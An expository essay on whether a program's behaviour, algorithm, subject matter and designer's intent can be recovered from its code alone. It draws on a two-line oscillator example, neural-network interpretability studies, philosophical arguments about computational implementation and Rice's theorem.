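# Whether a program's high-level behaviour can be recovered from its code alone

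## What it means to recover behaviour from code

Recovering behaviour from code means working out what a program does, and how, from the program itself, without help from its author, comments or manual. Engineers call this reverse engineering, and they practise it on malicious software, old programs whose source text nobody kept, and chips. Researchers now also practise it on neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, where it is called mechanistic interpretability. Code here means any complete specification that a machine executes, including source text, a processor's numeric instructions, and the numbers that fix what a neural network computes.

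How much an observer can recover depends a good deal on what counts as recovery. One observer might find that an unlabelled program sorts lists. Another might find that it does so by merging progressively longer sorted pieces. Both have learned something about the program, but neither knows yet whether the lists hold invoices or exam marks, or why anyone wanted them sorted. These differences are easier to see in a program small enough to work out completely.

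### A program without names

The program has two variables and repeats two lines:

```
a = a + 0.01 * b
b = b - 0.04 * a
```

Suppose a starts at 1 and b at 0. The first pass leaves a at 1 and lowers b to −0.04. The next brings a down to 0.9996 and b to about −0.08. So a falls, slowly and then faster, until it drops below zero, and from then on the second line raises b instead of lowering it. That looks like the start of an oscillation, and a little algebra confirms it. Putting the first line into the second gives one whole pass in terms of the old values:

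```
new a =  1.00 * a + 0.0100 * b
new b = -0.04 * a + 0.9996 * b
```

The 0.9996 is 1 − 0.04 × 0.01, because the second line uses the value of a that the first line has just changed. The four coefficients form a matrix, and its determinant and trace determine what happens when the two lines are repeated. The determinant is 1 × 0.9996 + 0.01 × 0.04, which is exactly 1, and the trace is 1 + 0.9996 = 1.9996. A matrix with determinant 1 and a trace between −2 and 2 acts as a rotation, apart from a fixed change of coordinates, and the trace equals 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle of rotation. Here θ is 0.0200003 radians, so a full turn takes 2π/θ, or about 314.15 passes. Neither variable grows or dies away over time. In exact arithmetic 4a² + 0.04ab + b² stays constant, so the pair (a, b) moves around an ellipse, with b swinging about twice as far as a.

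With a as position and b as velocity, the two lines above can simulate a mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k. Each 0.01-second step adds 0.01 times the velocity to the position, then subtracts 0.01 times k/m times the position from the velocity, where k/m = 4. The textbook period of such a spring is 2π/√4 seconds, about 3.14 seconds or 314 steps, which matches the code. But the same two lines also simulate the charge and current in a circuit where a capacitor C discharges through an inductor L, if 1/LC = 4. *Linear Systems and Review*, a chapter of The Feynman Lectures on Physics, sets the mechanical equation and the electrical equation one above the other and converts between them by replacing m with L, k with 1/C, and position with charge. LeCorbeiller and Yeung (1952) treat the two systems as realizations of a single equation.

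The Feynman Lectures on Physics describes how engineers could use an electrical circuit to learn how a planned car would shake on a bumpy road. Inductors represented the inertia of the wheels, capacitors the springs, and resistors the shock absorbers. The engineers fed in a voltage to represent the bumps, and they could turn a dial instead of changing a part. The circuit represented a car because the engineers had set it up that way, and someone who found it without knowing this could not have told from the circuit alone what it represented.

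An observer who has only the two lines is in the same position, with no grounds for choosing between spring and circuit. The oscillation is a regularity in the code, because it survives any renaming of a and b and lets the observer predict the values a thousand passes ahead. "Spring" is a label that a designer or reader attaches, and changing it doesn't change what the program does. Even the figure 4 depends on how the passes and variables are interpreted. If one pass stands for 0.02 second and b holds twice the velocity, the same two lines simulate a spring with k/m = 1. The period is 314 passes under all of these readings.

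### Function, algorithm, subject matter, intention

The function computed is the rule that gives an output for each input. For the oscillator, the input is a pair of starting values and a number of passes, and the output is the pair at the end. The algorithm is the series of steps the program takes to get there. A formula with sines and cosines could replace the loop and jump straight to, say, the thousandth pass. Apart from rounding, it would compute the same function by a different algorithm. The code would therefore show which algorithm a machine was using, but even a complete table of inputs and outputs would not.

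The boundary between one algorithm and another is less clear. *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports no general consensus on what an algorithm is. It describes a proposal by Giuseppe Primiero that two programs count as the same algorithm when the abstract machines that run them can match each other's moves step for step. An observer can often give a useful account of a program's method without meeting this demanding standard.

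Even the mathematical function a program computes depends on a convention for reading numerals as numbers. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, takes an example from the philosopher Michael Rescorla, a short program for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A machine receives the numerals 115 and 20 and prints 5, which is correct in base ten. In base thirteen the same numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1. The code specifies how the numerals are manipulated, but an observer also needs to know the base to tell whether the result is a divisor.

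Subject matter is the thing or process in the world that the program's states stand for, such as a spring, a circuit or a payroll. Rapaport gives a real example of the same steps serving two subjects: a method for analysing X-ray diffraction data that, after a few modifications, also solves Sudoku puzzles. He also cites an imaginary example from Jerry Fodor, in which a chess program and a simulation of the Six Day War have internal histories that match at every step. Philosophers dispute whether anything in the code or its use could favour one reading over another, but the oscillator's two lines alone do not.

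The designer's labels and intentions are even harder to recover from code. Primiero's scheme, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arranges a computational system in levels, from intention at the top through specification, algorithm, source text and machine instructions to execution at the bottom. Intention is a state of mind outside the system, so checking a specification against it would require access to the minds of the people involved. This matters in practice because a program's behaviour is an error only if it differs from what somebody wanted. If a phone app for blocking sales calls begins to block the owner's friends, it is broken, but somebody who knew only its instructions might describe it as a working filter with a wider list. Similarly, if whoever wrote the two-line program wanted a spring with friction but forgot the friction, the code would not show the omission.

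When the coefficients in the oscillator's two lines are equal in size and have suitable signs, the program draws a near-circle on a screen. Programmers have long credited this trick to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. According to masswerk's *Graphical Fun for the PDP-1 by David Mapes*, Minsky found the algorithm by accident, while Mapes, working independently at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, designed it deliberately. An observer could not tell from the instructions alone whether the programmer had planned the result.

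This division partly resembles one from cognitive science. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, the vision scientist David Marr (1976) held that one must understand a nervous system at four nearly independent levels, from the top down: the nature of the computation, the algorithm, the mechanisms that carry out the algorithm, and the hardware. Someone with anonymous code usually has the lower levels already and wants to work up to the function, then beyond it to the world and the designer.

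### Reading, calculating and running

The phrase "from the code alone" does not specify what an observer is allowed to do with the code. An observer who may only read the two-line program can see the opposite signs and make a fair guess that the values swing back and forth. One who may calculate can find the period without giving a or b a value. One who may run the program can choose starting values and count the passes until a and b return to them.

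Experimenters who work with neural networks usually count calculation as part of reading a network, but not execution. At the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, asked two language models to translate a game-playing network back into Python. The models could use Python to analyse the network's weights however they liked, but they could not run the network or any of its layers on inputs, or simulate the game. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) includes nearly the same rule in its instructions. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the language model Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights as plain text and had no tools.

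Calculating what a program does can overlap with running it. Suppose an analyst multiplies the oscillator's matrix by itself until the product has 314 factors. The result is very nearly the identity matrix, which leaves every pair of values unchanged. The analyst has supplied no input, but has in effect run the program from every starting point at once. This works because the program is linear, and most programs have no such shortcut.

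The distinction still matters, because running a program gives evidence only about the inputs somebody tried. A board of 100 squares, each empty or full, has about 10³⁰ positions, and no one will try them all. The code is finite. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, gives this as the main reason for studying a network's parameters, because they describe its behaviour over an enormous space of inputs without growing with that space. Working out the behaviour from that description can be hard, and theorems rule out any general method that always succeeds, but the code still contains the rare behaviours that no trial would hit.

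"Alone" also needs care, because readers use knowledge that isn't in the code. Someone who recognises a spring in the two lines already knows the physics. The format of the code can also let a reader apply outside knowledge. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* points out that a network with 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs looks like one for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, before anyone has read the numbers inside it. In the translation test by Goworek and colleagues, the models were given the game's rules and source code, at least in the main version. A correct answer in such a test shows what a reader can do with the code and that knowledge together.

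### Code needs a language and a machine

A program's behaviour depends on both its code and the rules a machine follows to execute it. In most languages, the machine runs the two-line program's assignments in order, so the second uses the new value of a, and the values follow a closed curve. Hardware design languages can also perform both assignments at once, using the old values. The determinant then rises from 1 to 1.0004, and the same code produces an outward spiral, with the oscillation growing by about 6.5 per cent every cycle.

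A programming language comes with a semantics, a set of rules that specifies what each construct does. An assignment, for instance, updates the machine's state in a particular way. Without such rules, the same code is compatible with many behaviours. In *Ideas of meaning in programs*, Wolfram considers somebody who has the starting data for a system but not its rules. Any rules will make the system do something, so this person needs some prior standard of meaningful behaviour to pick the right ones. Source text also leaves behaviour open if one cannot trust the compiler, the program that turns it into machine instructions. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed that a doctored compiler can plant a back door that leaves no trace in the source text.

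### Neural networks, weights and activations

A neural network is a program made almost entirely of multiplication and addition. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. A unit, or neuron, multiplies each input by a separate number, adds up the products and a constant, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common one replaces negative sums with zero. Units are grouped into layers. Each layer's results are the inputs to the next, and the last layer's results are the output, such as a score for each of ten possible digits.

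The multipliers and constants are called weights, and they stay the same while the network runs. The intermediate results that the units produce are called activations, and they vary with the input. The architecture is the number of layers and units, the connections between them, and the kind of bend. One of the game-playing networks that Goworek and colleagues studied has two inner layers of 32 units each and 20,486 weights, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights.

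The oscillator is almost such a network already. It can be written as one layer of two units, with no biases or nonlinearity and with weights 1, 0.01, −0.04 and 0.9996. When the layer's two outputs are fed back in as its next inputs, its activations are the successive values of a and b.

Weights count as code because, together with the architecture, they determine the output for every input, and because a machine executes them. Olah compares the weights to a compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory. A short, ordinary program looks up the weights as data, but an interpreter does the same with the text it runs, and people readily call that text a program. Changing the four weights above while keeping the architecture fixed changes the period or stops the oscillation, so the information about what this particular network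 does is in the weights.

Interpreting weights requires knowing how the network uses them, just as reading other code requires knowing its language. The prompt in *Same Fix, Different Weights* specifies the number of layers, the order of operations, and that each row of a weight table belongs to one output. An observer who read the oscillator's four weights by columns instead of rows would still find a period of 314 passes, because the trace and determinant stay the same. But they would wrongly conclude that *a* swings twice as far as *b*, when *b* actually swings twice as far as *a*.

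Marr's levels also fit networks less neatly than they fit ordinary software. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats multiplication by weights as implementation and looks for the algorithm at the level above. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that networks blur the boundary between those two levels, so a good explanation may have to involve both.

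### Weights that nobody wrote

A programmer starts from a goal, writes source code, and has a compiler turn it into instructions. Training a neural network usually starts with random weights, which are adjusted repeatedly in small steps to reduce the gap between the network's outputs on examples and their targets. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) describes this as going straight from objective to finished network, with nothing like source code in between. The goal of decompilation, which translates instructions back into readable source code, is normally to restore a text that once existed, but a trained network has no such text to restore.

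In *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, the computer scientist Tomas Petricek (2020) argues that ordinary programs and neural networks hardly differ in how they run, but do differ in how people make, understand and verify them. A programmer wrote every line of an ordinary program and chose every constant, so in principle one can find somebody who knows, or once knew, what a given line is for. To account for a single weight in a network, one would have to go back through the whole course of training. People do choose a network's objective and its examples, but the intention behind those choices concerns the network as a whole. Nobody gave the individual units a purpose or a name, so a label such as "car detector" comes from the researchers who later interpret the unit.

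Training doesn't necessarily produce the convenient variables that a human designer would choose without thinking. Suppose somebody trains the two-unit oscillator on recordings of a alone, taking a weighted sum of the two units as the output. A network whose units hold a + b and a − b would do as well as one that keeps a in one unit and b in the other. The first network's four weights would be 0.9848, −0.0248, 0.0252 and 1.0148. The simple 0.01 and 0.04 no longer appear, but the trace is still 1.9996 and the determinant still 1, so an observer who calculates the period gets the same answer as before.

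People and programs can also set weights by design, and these weights look different from learned ones. Goworek and colleagues examined a network for the arcade game Breakout that the language model GPT-6 Astra had written directly, number by number. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. These have a median size of 10 and run up to 1,000, so large that the units behave as on/off switches. In a network produced by ordinary training, nearly all the weights are in use, with a median size of 0.08 and none as large as 9, so every unit depends a little on almost everything before it.

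This affects how far one can generalise from a successful reading. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports tests of Astra's ability to work on networks' weights at rising levels of difficulty. Its success rate stayed at 100 per cent on constructed weights but declined on learned ones. Astra succeeded even on some constructed networks whose units the experimenters had shuffled and rescaled until nobody could see the design, so visible neatness does not explain the difference. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models under a constraint that forces most weights to zero. They could then isolate small parts that carry out particular tasks, with few connections and units that often correspond to natural concepts. These weights were also learned, which suggests that some of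 the difficulty with ordinary learned weights comes from how densely training connects the units.

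## Philosophical arguments over whether code has one correct reading

Trying to recover an algorithm from code assumes that there is a definite algorithm to recover. Some philosophers have denied this, usually in arguments about minds. If thinking is a kind of computation, as many cognitive scientists believe, then there should be a fact about which computation a brain performs, but it is hard to say what that fact consists in. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, asks why people describe laptops and nervous systems as computing but seldom describe stomachs, hurricanes or rocks that way. Most of this literature is about physical objects rather than program text, and some of the arguments are much weaker when the observer has the code.

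### A rock that runs every program

Hilary Putnam claimed, in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti 2017, *What is a physical realization*). A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule that fixes which state comes next. An open system is anything its surroundings can affect, such as a rock. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs Putnam's proof, which has only a few steps.

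Suppose the automaton has three states and goes from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. Now watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation from outside never stops disturbing it, so Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let s1 be the collection of all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second minute, and so on up to s7. These collections don't overlap, so one can give each of them a letter without contradiction:

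| Minute starting | State of the rock | Three-state automaton | Two-state automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | P |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | Q |
| 12:02 | s3 | C | P |
| 12:03 | s4 | A | Q |
| 12:04 | s5 | B | P |
| 12:05 | s6 | C | Q |
| 12:06 | s7 | A | P |

If a means "s1 or s4 or s7", b means "s2 or s5", and c means "s3 or s6", then during the seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, c, a, b, c, a, in step with the automaton. The last column matches the same rock to Putnam's example, an automaton that alternates between two states. The same method can produce a column for any other automaton without inputs.

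All this assumes that an object implements an automaton if its states, under some mapping, follow one another in the right order. Philosophers call this the simple mapping account. *Computation in Context* (2024) notes that the account is attractive because it suits a wide range of computational models, but that most philosophers now reject it.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle makes a similar but much simpler argument. He claims that the wall behind him is running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same formal structure as the program. A big enough wall would run every program. Searle sees this as a symptom of a deeper problem. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, which limits what it can be made of, but a computer, on the textbook definition, only needs states that an observer can treat as 0s and 1s.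 Searle grants that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the wall, but he thinks this wouldn't help, because whether a state is a 0 or a 1 would still depend on an outside interpretation.

An obvious objection to Putnam's table is that "s1 or s4 or s7" is a list, not a real state of the rock. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, since nobody seems to have an objective test for which states are natural. Another objection is that the computation comes from the mapping, because one must already know how the automaton runs to fill in the third column, and the rock contributes only seven distinct states. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, an online essay, rejects the arguments named in its title on grounds of computational complexity. The worry about mappings also applies to neural networks, since researchers have proved that flexible enough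 mappings can align any algorithm with any neural network.

### Transitions that never happened

Chalmers objects that the rock merely happens to go through the right states. To implement the automaton, it would have to move to a state that counts as B whenever it was in a state that counts as A, however it got there. If somebody had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have gone from s3 into a state that has no letter in the table. The automaton may also have states that this run never reaches. If the three-state machine also had states D and E, with a rule that D leads to E, the table wouldn't pick out any state of the rock as D, and there would be no reason to expect any state we chose as D to lead to E.

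Putnam has matched a trace, the series of states that an automaton passes through on one occasion. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002), a rejoinder to Chalmers, defends only this weaker result, that over a finite stretch of time every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. Whether a trace could be enough for a mind is a separate dispute. The difference is practical for someone with an anonymous program, because a log of a machine's past states is only a trace, and Putnam's table shows how little a trace settles about what the machine computes. Code, unlike the rock, also contains the rule for states that no run has reached.

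Chalmers then shows that the new requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose an object contains a clock, meaning any part that steps reliably through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning any part that stays where somebody sets it. A mark on a rock can serve as a dial. We can count the clock's ticks as A, B, C, A and so on when the dial is at 1, and as D, E and whatever follows when it is at 2. The dial is in fact at 1, but if it had been at 2, the object would have gone from D to E, as the rule requires. So every object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers attributes this to the simplicity of such automata, which never branch because each state has only one possible successor.

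Adding inputs only partly solves the problem. Suppose an object has a dial and a memory that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, as a running video camera would. One can then label each memory state with the state that the automaton would have reached after those inputs, so the object implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. Chalmers gives the example of two machines that print zero whatever number they receive. One does nothing else, while the other first works through an exhaustive calculation to find out whether the number is prime. If the first machine has such a memory and a dial, it meets all the conditions for running the prime test. This is the troubling case for reverse engineering, because the algorithm remains undetermined even when the function computed is fixed.

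Chalmers avoids this problem by requiring states to have separate parts. In a combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of components. Each component has its own rule for how it depends on the rest, and each must correspond to a distinct region of the object. The memory trick then fails because the first component's next value usually depends on the other components, which a record kept in the first region alone leaves out. To repair the trick, every region would have to keep a record of every other region. With three components, the records would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, too long for any physical object to store.

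In practice, then, the triviality problem almost disappears for anything with many interacting parts. Chalmers admits that the astronomically large false implementations are still logically possible. One suggested repair is to require a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition instead of a patchwork, but Chalmers leaves the details open. Requiring each variable to have its own distinct region may also be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves values around as space becomes free. This matters little to someone reading source text, where a variable is a separate part wherever the machine stores it. It matters more with neural networks, because training can spread one variable over many units, and then the observer has to find the parts before applying the test.

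Chalmers also thinks that this answers Searle's wall example. Most objects implement more than one automaton, much as a computer can run several programs at once. An observer can choose which automaton to talk about, but whether the object implements it is still a matter of fact. *A Perspective on Putnam’s Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) addresses the inverse problem of finding a procedure that identifies the automaton a physical system naturally implements, which is close to what a reverse engineer wants. However, getting all the transitions right doesn't answer Searle's deeper objection, which was to treating states as 0s and 1s.

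### One gate, two functions

An electronic gate has two inputs and an output, each at either a low or a high voltage. Its output is high when both inputs are high, and otherwise low. The first three columns below describe what the gate does, and the last two translate each row into 0s and 1s under opposite conventions.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | High = 1, low = 0 | High = 0, low = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
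| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The fourth column is the truth table of AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. The fifth is the truth table of OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Both readings pass Chalmers's tests, because they agree about every voltage the gate would produce under any circumstances. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* calls this computational indeterminacy and traces its discussion through many authors. Shagrir used a pair of gates as early as 2001, in *Content, Computation and Externalism*.

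Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, gets more readings by letting each input and output have its own labelling convention. The example is a device with a knob, a switch and a pointer, each with two positions. Three independent choices of labels give eight readings, which are plain AND, plain OR, and six ANDs or ORs with one or both inputs negated.

Arithmetic can also be read in more than one way. A four-bit adder that receives 0101 and 1101 outputs 0010 after dropping the final carry. If the bits stand for unsigned numbers, the adder has added 5 and 13 and got 2, because the count returns to 0 after 15. In two's complement, 1101 stands for −3, and the adder has correctly subtracted 3 from 5. Stoica concludes that a computer cannot think unambiguously even about a number.

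That conclusion is stronger than the gate example supports. Under all eight labellings, one combination of inputs gives a different output from the other three. No labelling can therefore make the gate an exclusive or, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1 and so divides the four combinations two and two. Some circuits compute the same function even when the labels for high and low voltage are swapped throughout. A full adder, for example, adds three bits and outputs the sum as a two-bit number. If its inputs are high, low and low, the sum is 1 + 0 + 0 = 01 under one convention and 0 + 1 + 1 = 10 under the opposite one, and the same pair of output voltages is correct for both. This holds for every combination of inputs, so the circuit is a full adder under either convention. A circuit therefore does fix a function up to a choice of labels, and how much difference the choice makes depends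 on the circuit.

In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir looks for the missing fact outside the gate. Frances Egan's *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* retells the case under discussion, in which one physical system connects a pair of sensors to a mechanical arm. In one setting the arm moves only when both sensors respond, and in the other it moves when either does. The gate in the table can produce both results. If the sensors go high when touched and the arm moves on a high voltage, the arm needs both touches. If the sensors drop to low when touched and the arm moves on a low voltage, either touch is enough. People would call the same gate AND in the first machine and OR in the second.

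Shagrir uses the case against Egan, who thinks that a computational theory specifies a mathematical function. He argues that a theory that leaves out the interpretation of the voltages cannot distinguish AND from OR, which makes the mathematics only a gloss on the theory. Others accept something like this result. Shagrir lists Gualtiero Piccinini, Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo among those who deny that interpretation belongs to a computational theory at all. Piccinini identifies a computation by the mechanism that carries it out and by what the mechanism is for, regardless of what its states represent. Dewhurst appeals to physical properties alone, so on his view the first three columns of the table are enough to identify the computation. This implies that an AND gate made of transistors and one made of water pipes compute different things, which most engineers would find odd. *Teleofunction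 in the Service of Computational Individuation* defends an appeal to teleofunction, which is what a system was designed or naturally selected to do.

In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir separate the choice of labels from an earlier choice about which physical states to group together. For example, a gate with three voltage levels might output high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and middle otherwise. If low and middle both count as 0, the gate computes AND; if middle and high both count as 1, it computes OR. In source code, the programming language has usually settled the grouping, because a Boolean variable is either true or false. A neural network's activations vary continuously, so an observer has to decide where one state ends and the next begins.

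None of these positions gives someone who can examine only the gate a reason to prefer AND. Shagrir appeals to the gate's surroundings, defenders of teleofunction appeal to its history or purpose, and Dewhurst drops the question. Source text seems less ambiguous because the rules of a language fix what "and" does to the values true and false, but those rules don't fix what the variables represent. In a line that starts a motor when p and q are both true, the condition may mean that both doors are shut. A programmer who preferred to record whether doors were open would have written the same safety rule with "or".

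### When the structure fits anything

The step from a program's states to doors, springs or payrolls raises a difficulty that the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that people can know only the structure of the world beyond their perceptions, and nothing of its qualities. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, first explains what it means for two systems to have the same structure. If someone draws a dot for each person in a group and joins the dots of people who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, because the dots can be paired with the people so that the lines match the acquaintances exactly. Two systems can therefore share a structure even if they are made of different things.

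Newman then objects that a claim about structure is almost empty if the relation can be any relation. The three-state automaton goes from A to B to C and back to A. We can give the Eiffel Tower, last Tuesday and the number 7 the same structure by defining a relation that holds only from the tower to Tuesday, from Tuesday to 7, and from 7 to the tower. So someone who learns that something in the world has the program's structure learns only that the world contains at least three things.

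Newman considers the objection that this relation is fictitious, meaning that it amounts to no more than a list of the things it connects. But it is easy to invent relations that are not fictitious in this sense. Suppose the structure requires a relation between one object and each of three others. If the objects are named a, α, β and γ, the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" has that structure and is more than a list. A defender of Russell would then have to exclude trivial relations in favour of important ones, but Newman sees no possible criterion of importance for relations when all one knows is which things they connect.

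The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* describes how William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived the argument in 1985 against the idea that we learn from a theory only that unobserved relations with a certain structure exist. If the theory's observational consequences are true and there are enough objects, such relations must exist, so the theory adds almost nothing to its observations. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi reply that only natural or causally significant properties should count. Demopoulos answers that theories can make significant claims about unnatural relations too, and that a theory's meaning doesn't depend on a commitment to natural ones. Melia and Saatsi favour a version that adds phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the language. Yudell (2010) argues in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism* that this version still needs the restriction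 on properties they had hoped to avoid, and that naturalness may be indispensable.

An observer who knows how the machine executes a program knows how its successive states are related, because the machine turns each one into the next. Code is therefore not a bare structure in Newman's sense. Newman himself concluded that Russell needed at least one directly known relation of this kind. His objection doesn't undermine an account of the algorithm, but it does apply when the observer supposes that the program's states also stand for something else.

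The appeal to natural relations rules out absurd readings, since nothing in nature leads from the Eiffel Tower to last Tuesday. But it leaves several sensible ones, and the two-line oscillator could still be about either a spring or a circuit. Natural law connects position and velocity in a spring, and it also connects charge and current in a circuit.

### Patterns worth betting on

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than a bit-by-bit report, whether or not anyone can find it. This test needs no prior list of natural properties. His example is a frame of 900 dots that shows black and white bars with some random errors. Reporting every dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of the errors is usually shorter, unless there are so many errors that listing them takes more bits than describing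 the bars saves.

A description can ignore errors and still be useful for prediction. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for frequent mistakes, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. If both patterns are real, both people get rich from their bets.

Dennett's best example for readers of code is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell turns off. One can in principle build a computer from these cells that plays chess against itself, in a self-reproducing design of roughly 10¹³ cells. An observer who knows only the rule can predict everything, but must update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps to see a single move. Someone who recognises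 the chess program can guess the move by thinking about chess. Dennett adds that the array would almost certainly mean nothing to anyone who didn't know such a computer was possible.

Putnam's rock fails Dennett's test. The description of the rock as an automaton is a table with one row per minute, which is no shorter than the run it describes and doesn't help predict what the rock will do next. The relation between the Eiffel Tower, last Tuesday and 7 fails in the same way, because it can be defined only by a list. Dennett's test therefore supplies some of the objectivity that Chalmers found lacking in talk of natural states.

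The length of a description doesn't fully settle which reading of code is correct, because length depends on the language used, and someone could invent a single word for "s1 or s4 or s7". Dennett answers the crudest version of this trick by noting that a naming scheme must work for every possible frame of dots, so the names take as many bits as the dots themselves. He still acknowledges a "loose but unbreakable link to observers" in the idea of a pattern. Wallace (2024) applies real patterns to the different objects that physics describes at different scales, finds that they give only part of the answer, and looks to mathematical structure for the rest.

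The oscillation easily qualifies as a real pattern in Dennett's sense. During the first thousand passes through the loop, the variable `a` stays within about 0.01 of the cosine of 0.02 times the number of passes. This formula is far shorter than a list of the thousand numbers and lets one predict any of them without running the loop. A reader who says "spring" and one who says "circuit" both use it, so they make the same bets and win the same money. Neither word improves on the formula. The two readers could bet differently only if there were more to bet on, such as further files from the same project or a device connected to the program.

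Dennett also allows for readings that conflict. Jones and Brown might interpret the same person in ways that predict equally well over the long run but disagree on important occasions, each dismissing different failures as noise. Dennett holds that there may then be no deeper fact about who is right. In a footnote, he describes a similar dispute in which two people agree on everything a machine will do but take it for different Turing machines, and so disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He says there is no answer to the question of which Turing machine it really is.

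### Which level each argument reaches

The dispute over the rock concerns which algorithm a system runs. Having the code largely resolves it, because the code gives the transitions that a single run leaves out and usually divides the state into parts. The three-level gate shows that the problem remains wherever the observer must decide what counts as a state. Newman's objection concerns subject matter, and the appeal to natural relations only partly answers it. Dennett's test supports confident claims about function and algorithm, but it cannot distinguish between two subjects that lead to the same predictions. The dispute over which of a machine's outputs are errors concerns the designer's intentions.

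The AND/OR gate example concerns the function computed, which looks like the easiest of the four levels to recover. If Shagrir is right, an observer needs to know about the sensors and the arm to say which function the gate computes. If the defenders of teleofunction are right, the observer needs to know what the gate is for. On either view, the observer cannot always identify the function before considering the world and the designer, because the function's name may already depend on them. From the gate alone, the observer can report only that one combination of inputs gives a different output from the other three.

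## Theorems on what no general method can recover

A program's code alone determines whether it ever prints a certain word, regardless of labels, how anyone reads a voltage or what the author meant. Even so, no single method can answer such questions for all programs.

### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can correctly tell, for every program text and input, whether the run will finish or go on forever. If such a program existed, somebody could write a second one that uses it to check whether a given program finishes when run on its own text, then loops forever if it does and stops if it doesn't. Run on its own text, this second program would finish exactly if it ran forever, which is impossible.

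In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result about halting to nearly every question about the function a program computes. His theorem covers any property that depends only on that function, so that two programs with the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

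To see why, suppose somebody had a program called `squares` that reads any program's text and always tells correctly whether it computes the square of its input. To find out whether some program `a` finishes on an input `i`, one could write this:

```
def t(n):
    a(i)
    return n * n
```

The program `t` first runs `a` on `i` and ignores the result. If that run finishes, `t` returns n², so it is a squaring program. If the run never finishes, `t` never returns anything, so it isn't one. Running `squares` on `t` would therefore show whether `a` finishes on `i`. This would work for every `a` and `i`, but Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case, so `squares` cannot exist.

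The same proof works for any other property of the function if a program that has the property replaces the last line. The proof assumes that a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property. If such a program has it, the same proof works for the property's negation, because a method that decides one also decides the other.

The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains an "if" statement, which anyone can check. Some questions about the algorithm are also easy. One can find out whether a program takes more than a thousand steps on a given input by running it for a thousand steps. Others are as hard as the halting problem. For example, knowing whether `t` ever reaches its last line requires knowing whether `a` finishes on `i`. Questions about a program's subject matter can also be this hard, once someone states them in exact mathematical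 form. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, defines what it means for a computer to simulate a physical universe, then uses Rice's theorem to show that many questions about such simulations are undecidable, so no program can answer them correctly in every case.

### Single programs, cautious tools and bounded machines

Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but somebody may still be able to prove what a particular program does. The determinant and trace settled the oscillator's behaviour for every starting point and any number of passes. Other short programs are much harder to analyse. One example is a loop that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that isn't a sum of two primes. A programmer can read it in a minute, but proving whether it stops requires settling a conjecture that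 Christian Goldbach raised in 1742.

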